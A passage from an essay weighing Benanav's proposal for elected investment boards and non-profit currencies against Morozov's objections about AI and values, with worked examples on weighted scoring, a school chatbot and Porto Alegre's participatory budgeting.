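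Morozov denies this last charge in *Cultivating Meaning*, his reply to the forum, and his essay supports him, since it makes any such liberation depend on a radical political project. He also denies that he is against solving problems. He says Storm's walker has long-term projects, but their exact form depends on how the walker interprets what he comes across. This is more plausible than the essay's claim that Storm's method involves no predefined problems, but also more modest. Most good engineers revise their aims as they work, so the method would differ from ordinary design only in degree.

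Morozov replies to Winograd that care is central to his own idea of intelligence, and that he doesn't want more playful AI. He wants a project outside AI that would use some of the same technology to help people develop interests and skills, and so find more things meaningful. Tang praises Japanese manufacturing for involving workers and India's public digital systems for reaching farmers. Morozov objects that the factories remained hierarchical and that the Indian systems mainly serve Indian capitalists. He wants a path of development outside capitalism. His position is consistent, but it leaves a developer with little to do until the politics changes.

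### What someone could build, and how to test it

Some of Morozov's proposal could be carried out without a revolution. For example, a public library could run a shared version of his language program. If 10,000 learners each generate 60 stories, the AI has to write 600,000. If they share a collection of 20,000 and each add five of their own, it writes only 70,000. Learners could correct the stories, turn them into plays or use them for something the library hadn't planned. Morozov would accept some loss of personalisation to make this sharing possible.

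The library wouldn't have to rent a model from OpenAI if it could use a public one. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) describes Apertus, a Swiss public model with 70 billion parameters that cost a tiny fraction of what the big companies spend each year. The Swiss aimed to make it broadly useful rather than as advanced as possible. Public ownership would remove the pressure to sell more queries, but a public body can still build an ordinary homework machine on a public model.

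Workers can also take control of how they use a tool. The journalist Brian Merchant, another of the forum's respondents, describes how American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a three-year contract that let them decide how to use AI in their own writing. They began by refusing the studios' plans, which gave them room to experiment.

Morozov's own account shows how such efforts can go wrong. Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, cited Storm's essay in 1970, but his lab took money from corporations and the Pentagon, and its playfulness was eventually used to sell gadgets. Seymour Papert wanted children to explore with computers, which eventually led to the failed "one laptop per child" scheme. Morozov concludes that politics has to come first. The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, written in a later dispute over socialism, objects that he relies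 on open-ended experiment when people should agree on purposes.

Morozov doesn't explain how anyone would know that a tool had strengthened ecological reason. A simple score would defeat the purpose. For example, if a library had to report how many new uses its readers had found, its staff would soon count trivial ones. A city could instead randomly assign groups of residents to one of two budgeting tools. One would offer ten options chosen by officials, and the other would also let residents add options and challenge the model's assumptions. Researchers could count how many of the final proposals were new and ask people who had not taken part whether they were good.

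Finding new ends isn't enough, because a casino also gives people desires they didn't have when they walked in. The researchers would have to ask the residents a year later, when they were no longer using the tool, whether they still wanted what they had chosen and could explain what had changed their minds.

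## Benanav's plan for investment by many criteria, and the objections to it

Money spent on a shared language program or a city's budgeting tool can't be spent on something else. Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, has designed an economy around such choices. Investors now mainly fund what they expect to be profitable. Under his plan, published in two *New Left Review* essays in 2025, elected boards would fund projects for their effects on care, the climate, working conditions and other goals as well as efficiency, and nobody would earn a return. Morozov objected that the plan rests on a misunderstanding of how people form their goals, and the two argued about it in *The Ideas Letter*.

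Benanav (2025), in *Más allá del capitalismo—1*, the Spanish edition of the first essay, gives the pursuit of profit some credit for the roughly twentyfold rise in average real incomes in the richest countries since the 1820s. But he objects to organising an economy around any single measure, and thinks a socialist state that maximised output instead of profit would repeat the mistake. He also expects little from corporate responsibility schemes, because firms turn each value into a target, meet it on paper and carry on as before. Benanav would take control of investment away from private investors, whereas Acemoglu would steer them with taxes and other incentives.

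### Credits for people and points for firms

Benanav (2025), in *Más allá del capitalismo—2*, proposes two digital currencies, credits and points, that cannot be exchanged for each other. People receive credits, partly as a basic income and partly as pay, and spend them on things like clothes, restaurant meals and holidays. Public services guarantee everyone housing, health care and schooling. Firms use points to rent labour, land and machines and to buy supplies from one another. Credits disappear when spent in a shop, and points disappear when a firm pays rent with them or fails to use them in time.

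Technical Associations, which are part trade union and part professional body, hire workers out to firms and pay the workers in credits at rates that the professions negotiate among themselves. Firms don't set wages, so a firm that cuts its costs can't pay its workers more. It also has no shareholders to reward.

Citizens decide how to divide the points. In Benanav's illustration, 25 percent go to public services, 25 percent to firms that make consumer goods, 20 percent to associations, 15 percent to administration and 15 percent to future investment. If there are a billion points in a quarter, consumer-goods firms share 250 million. A bakery chain that attracts 2 percent of consumers' spending gets 5 million, and if its share halves, so does its budget. Effective demand therefore still determines how much bread the chain can make, but incomes are more equal than today, and nobody can turn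 the chain's success into a private fortune.

Benanav makes points expire so that firms have no reason to hoard them. Governments already use expiring budgets, with discouraging results. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that US federal agencies spent almost five times as much in the last week of the financial year as in an ordinary week, and that the computing projects they bought then were lower in quality. Benanav would let firms return points they didn't need and would make production cycles overlap, which might reduce the rush to spend. But his investment boards are also supposed to spend their whole allocation every cycle. Letting firms and boards carry a small reserve forward would probably prevent some waste without bringing back private profit.

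### How a school district would get an AI system

In The Ideas Letter, Benanav gives the example of AI in education. A school can try existing AI tools whenever it likes, using its operating budget and its teachers' time. But developing a new program for a whole district's curriculum, with the hardware and technical staff to run it, might cost 20 to 30 million points. The education sector has only 100 million a year to invest, so the proposal has to go to an Investment Board.

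Suppose teachers at one school have used a chatbot for a year to comment on pupils' drafts, and now want a version for the whole district at a cost of 25 million points. Every proposal needs a firm that can carry it out, so they find one that can build the chatbot, and together they describe the costs, suppliers, risks and expected benefits. They receive some credits for this work whether or not the board approves the proposal.

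They can also consult the Data Matrix, an open ledger of all spending in points and, anonymously, in credits. It includes figures on energy, emissions, working conditions and well-being. Machine-learning programs use this data to forecast the effects of the board funding the system, such as how much electricity it would use. Like other machine-learning programs, these minimise a loss, but they only advise, and Benanav does not combine the indicators into one score. People can also dispute the indicators. Benanav imagines an association of carers rejecting time-and-motion studies in favour of interviews. Teachers might likewise insist on recording how well pupils write without the chatbot.

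The board consists of elected representatives of workers, users and communities, along with experts elected by the Technical Associations. Benanav leaves the election rules open. Each sector could elect its own board, parties could compete for seats on all the boards in one national vote, or a board could have two chambers, one elected each way. The choice could decide what happens to the chatbot, because teachers and parents on an education board might judge it by what happens in classrooms, while national parties might fight over AI in general.

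The board's staff check the cost estimates, and members hear from experts and the public before they vote. Suppose upkeep takes 40 million of the 100 million points, leaving 60 million. Besides the chatbot, the board has requests for new school roofs at 30 million and a training centre for classroom assistants at 20 million. The three together cost 75 million, so the board can fund any two but not all three. Members who think a proposal would damage long-term goals can start a veto procedure. If the proposal is blocked, its supporters can revise it and try again.

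Parents who want no AI in schools could campaign through what Benanav calls the Free Sector. Everyone receives the same number of "free points", so a wealthy supporter of the chatbot could not outspend the parents. People can give their points only to voluntary associations, such as political groups, churches and amateur research clubs, which may spend them on rooms and equipment but not on wages.

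If the board funds the system, an Evaluation Committee later examines how it has worked. Its members, chosen by lot, include workers from similar organisations, users, experts and local people. Benanav compares competition for investment to competition among scientists, who want recognition more than money. But scientists also learn to please reviewers. Nishi and colleagues followed flagged conference papers and found that more had changed their wording than their methods. Firms would soon learn to write persuasively about care, and the committee would have to check whether they provided it, so its review may matter more than the board's vote.

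### Four projects and three sets of weights

Some engineers would ask why the board needs to argue at all, when a computer could score each proposal on every goal and add up the results. The formula would be

score = w₁ × efficiency + w₂ × care + w₃ × low emissions

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. Here are four invented projects, rated from 0 to 10 on each goal, with their total scores under three sets of weights.

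| Project | Efficiency | Care | Low emissions | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Project C ranks first with equal weights, Project A when efficiency counts most, and Project B when care counts most. The ratings are the same in every case, and more data about the projects would not show which weights are right.

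Equal weights are no more neutral than the others. If the engineers had rated emissions from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, the emissions scores would be half as large, and B would beat C with equal weights. Whoever designs the scale influences the result, even if everyone believes they have treated the goals alike.

A board that can fund only one of the four can still rule out D mathematically, without arguing about values. B scores one point higher than D on every goal, so it beats D whatever the weights, as long as none of them is negative. Decision theorists say that B dominates D, and they call a set of options like this partially ordered because some pairs have a definite ranking and others don't. The board still has to choose among A, B and C. Benanav's Evaluation Committees look for the same kind of failing as D's when they ask whether a firm could have done better on some goals without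 doing worse on others.

The board's members can choose a project without agreeing on weights. Suppose three members each hold one of the three sets of weights. If each votes for a favourite, A, B and C get one vote apiece. If they compare the projects two at a time, B beats both A and C by two votes to one, so B wins. An economist could work backwards from that decision to weights that would justify it, as Kasy does with a lender's decisions, but the board never adopted those weights.

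Pairwise voting doesn't always produce a winner. With other preferences, A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A. A board could instead set minimum standards. If every project must score at least 4 on each goal, only B and D qualify, and B wins. If the minimum is 3, C also qualifies and the argument starts again. Benanav cites the ecological economist Joan Martínez-Alier, who pointed out that goals without a common unit can still be compared rationally. The example supports this, since people can give good reasons for B. But others can give good reasons for C, and the result may depend on the voting rule.

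### Morozov's objection that values form through use

Morozov opened the exchange with *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. He calls Benanav's plan unusually detailed but thinks it treats technology as a neutral tool that citizens can use for whatever goals they choose. Marcuse and Feenberg had already rejected that view, and Morozov thinks AI makes it harder to defend because people discover what AI is for only after they start using it.

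He asks readers to imagine a board that requires AI to be fair on agreed measures, protect privacy, save energy and promote well-being. He calls the result "woke AI by democratic mandate" and suspects that people would still feel that someone had designed it without consulting them. He cites as a precedent how companies adjusted image generators to produce more diverse pictures. He thinks people mocked these changes because diversity appeared as a fixed setting instead of growing out of a change in how people live.

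Morozov's deeper objection is that the board's reasoning is circular. Its members need values to judge AI, but using AI changes those values. For example, parents may want a school chatbot that never writes a sentence for a pupil. After two years with it, some may stop caring whether children can draft an essay alone, while others may value that ability more. Both groups will then judge the chatbot by standards it helped shape. Morozov notes that nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, yet millions of users and a few product teams are already settling what that means for teaching and friendship.

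He would prefer many public experiments to one system of boards. A city might train open models on local documents and let residents set the rules for using the models in clinics and housing offices. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. People would try such arrangements, live with them, and change or abandon them.

The circularity is real, but it is no reason to prefer Morozov's experiments to Benanav's boards, since a city's model would also change the values of the residents who set its rules. People can still judge a technology that has changed their values. Those who have come to depend on their phones still complain about them, and schools that once welcomed phones have banned them. Pupils, teachers and parents should therefore be able to vote again after they have used the chatbot, and the district should keep its writing teachers until then.

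### Scarcity and second thoughts

Benanav begins his rebuttal in The Ideas Letter by noting that small trials are cheap, but models for a city's schools, clinics and housing offices need data, engineers, computing power and energy that other projects also need. Morozov does not explain who would decide which projects get these resources. Benanav argues that if nobody decides openly, profit, lobbying or officials will determine the outcome.

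Members of Benanav's boards would choose between rival projects, such as automated indoor farms and small ecological ones, and learn from the results what they think of each. They wouldn't settle on values first, for example by voting on how much care is worth, and apply them afterwards. Benanav argues that people often change their values by acting, as when they have a child or move to another country, and that AI is not special in this respect. He expects members to keep disagreeing.

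This answers much of Morozov's opening essay. The boards would not have to approve every experiment, because schools and firms could try things within their own budgets, and a later board could reverse an earlier board's decisions. But reversal would be harder than Benanav suggests. Once a district has spent 25 million points on a chatbot, rewritten its lessons and trained its staff, a new majority can't recover those points or years. The board could reduce the risk by releasing the points in stages, with 3 million for five schools in the first year and the rest only if their teachers and pupils want to continue.

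Part of the rebuttal is out of date. Benanav wrote that AI agents (systems that plan and carry out complex tasks on their own) "are repeatedly announced but remain undelivered". The latest scores on the Remote Labor Index show that agents now complete many freelance projects to a professional's standard. He also wrote that AI has not had the rapid fall in costs seen in solar panels and batteries. He may be right about the price of the best models, but the cost of a given level of performance has fallen steeply, as Stanford HAI's comparison of a small open model with Grok 4 suggests.

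The argument about scarcity doesn't depend on either claim. A board could reject useless agents as easily as project D. But agents do work, which makes the board's choice harder, because the same hour of computing might help a school, a hospital or a laboratory that designs batteries. Better agents could make the school's program far cheaper to write, perhaps so cheap that no board would need to approve it. But the district would still need computers and electricity to run it, and people usually ask for more software when it gets cheaper.

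Benanav argues that the shift to clean energy is a stronger candidate for a technological revolution than AI, partly because AI had delivered so little when he wrote. That ranking is now harder to defend, and someone who agrees with him about investment boards could reasonably vote to spend more on AI than he would.

### Weatherby on replacing executives

Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, argues in The Ideas Letter's *Automate the C-Suite* that both men overlook how closely AI is tied to the economics of capitalism. Like Recht, he traces the mathematics of optimisation to the 1940s, and he adds that many of the same people developed rational choice theory and the electronic computer. George Dantzig, who invented a standard method for solving problems such as finding the cheapest diet, needed faster calculation and turned to John von Neumann, who was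 then designing computers. Weatherby sees today's AI as the product of this one movement, so he thinks it makes little sense to discuss the technology and the ideology separately.

Weatherby concludes from this history that if a company's purpose is to make the best decision from the available data, AI should logically replace its executives. Anthropic has tried something like this on a small scale by letting its model Claude run a vending machine. Claude ordered a live fish, gave away a games console and failed to make a profit. The company then added a second model as chief executive, which lectured the first about discipline and joined it in late-night conversations about "eternal transcendence". Weatherby expects human chief executives to keep their jobs and is not proposing to abolish the role, but argues that their pay looks harder to justify if a machine could in principle do the work.

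The shared history is a good reason to doubt that optimisation is a neutral tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool can serve only capitalists. Weatherby mentions that Dantzig's method also made a planned economy seem possible, and that its matrices came from Wassily Leontief's attempts to map a whole nation's industry. Replacing a chief executive with a program would still leave the shareholders in place. They would choose what the program maximised, presumably profit, so Kasy's question about who sets the objective would remain.

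Morozov disputes the account of what executives do, arguing that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions by telling investors a story about the future and that management is the least important part of their work. Benanav's boards would remove the need to persuade investors, but somebody would still have to persuade voters.

### Pursuing care efficiently

In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov replies that Benanav has defended the wrong point. Morozov's worry was alienation, not that boards would stifle innovation. By alienation he means the sense that a value means less to people the more committees it passes through before it reaches them. He also reads the plan as a one-way system in which associations in the Free Sector create values, boards turn them into budgets, and firms carry them out. In such a system, nothing a nurse learns about care while caring for someone seems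 to get back to the boards or associations.

The second complaint is overstated, because Benanav's plan gives nurses ways to convey their experience to the people who decide. They run their own workplaces, write proposals, elect members of the health board and can ask the Data Matrix to measure care differently. The worry about alienation is harder to dismiss, since a teacher who voted against the district's chatbot will still have to work with it. Any collective decision has this effect on the minority, including one made by the residents who govern Morozov's city models. Leaving more of the budget with individual schools would help, but a school can't build everything alone.

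Morozov's strongest objection is that efficiency, which Benanav lists as one goal beside care and sustainability, would determine how firms pursue the other goals. Each firm has a fixed budget. If it keeps failing to balance that budget or meet the board's standards, it can go into receivership, and its workers temporarily lose control of production. Morozov concludes that the firm must "efficiently pursue care" and pursue sustainability efficiently too. He says nobody yet knows what it would mean to pursue care caringly, and that a plan built around firms gives people no place to find out.

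Suppose a home-care service has six carers who each work eight hours a day. Ignoring travel, they can make 96 half-hour visits or 48 hour-long visits. If Morozov's point is only that they can't do both, it applies to every society, including his own, because an hour spent with one patient can't be spent with another. Wasting time would not make a carer more caring, and choosing carefully how to spend those hours can be part of caring.

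The objection is stronger when it concerns what the evaluators can see. They can easily count visits, so the half-hour service will look twice as productive, but they will find it much harder to record that a carer stayed because a widower wanted to talk about his wife. Benanav tries to guard against this by letting firms explain their choices and by asking evaluators to use judgement instead of a single scale. That will help a committee that spends a week with one service, but a committee with 200 services to review will be tempted to rank them by the numbers. Carers who know this will shorten their visits, and if the committee added a score for kindness, they would have to manage that score too.

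So the criticism shows that having many goals doesn't stop people from treating each one as a target, though it doesn't show that the plan is capitalism in disguise. Benanav could respond by leaving some activities out of the regular scoring. A home-care service, for example, might have to prove that it spends its money honestly and keeps its patients safe, and otherwise answer only to patients, families and fellow carers who visit. Such a service would be harder to compare with others, and some bad services would escape notice for longer.

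Morozov also argues that scarcity is not simply given. What people count as a resource, or as competing uses of it, depends on history, and sometimes a third possibility removes a dilemma. The schools would not have to choose between a chatbot and a training centre if classroom assistants learned their work by helping pupils with an existing free model. Ecological reason, in his sense, may be a good way to notice such possibilities. The board should look for one, but if it hasn't found one by the day of the vote, it still has to choose among requests for 75 million points when it has only 60 million.

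### Voting on budgets in Porto Alegre

No country has tried Benanav's system, but some cities have let residents vote on public investment. The best-known case is Porto Alegre in southern Brazil, which began participatory budgeting in 1989. Residents met in district assemblies to rank needs such as sewers, paving and housing, and elected delegates who negotiated the city's investment plan. The city divided the money among districts using a weighted formula like the one for projects A to D. The formula was based on how badly a district lacked a service, how many people lived there and how highly residents had ranked that service. The delegates could change the rules from year to year.

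This suggests that people can agree on weights when the goals are few, the consequences are visible and they can soon revise the formula. Benanav's boards might sometimes consider a formula fairer than voting on each project, since it stops a well-connected district from winning every time.

Elsewhere in Brazil, municipalities that adopted participatory budgeting spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health and saw infant mortality fall, according to Sónia Gonçalves's *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (2014). Those municipalities may also have had governments that cared more about the poor, which could explain part of these changes.

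Residents can judge sewers more easily than AI. People on a street without a sewer know what they lack and can see whether the city has built it, but they would find it harder to tell whether a chatbot was making their children better writers. Benanav notes that large participatory schemes struggle to handle complicated questions, keep people involved and stop some voices from dominating, so he prefers elected boards to mass meetings. But elections move decisions further from the people affected by them, which brings back Morozov's worry about alienation.

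Porto Alegre also shows how much such schemes depend on who holds office. The city government chose to share its power over investment, and later governments let the process weaken. Benanav's boards would control far more money, so the people who control it now would resist them harder. Morozov complains that Benanav doesn't explain how to overcome this resistance, and doubts that anyone would want to. He expects most people to prefer colonising Mars to attending meetings about which lights to turn off.

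In *Beyond capitalism*, Benanav (2026) proposes a transition through a series of major reforms, each of which shifts the balance of power and makes the next one possible, so that not everything has to change at once. This gives his plan a way to be carried out, but it doesn't create the enthusiasm that Morozov finds missing. People in Porto Alegre did give up their evenings for budget meetings, but they could expect those meetings to get a road paved.

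A government could start with a single board for school technology, using ordinary money and the existing education budget. Some districts would keep their usual purchasing process, and others, chosen at random, would send large proposals to an elected board and review them again after two years. Researchers could compare what each group bought, what it abandoned and whether pupils and teachers were glad of the purchases. They would learn little about the two currencies, because the firms selling to the schools would still be working for profit. But they could learn whether a board that includes users ever rejects impressive technology, such as a chatbot, to fund basic needs, such as roof repairs.
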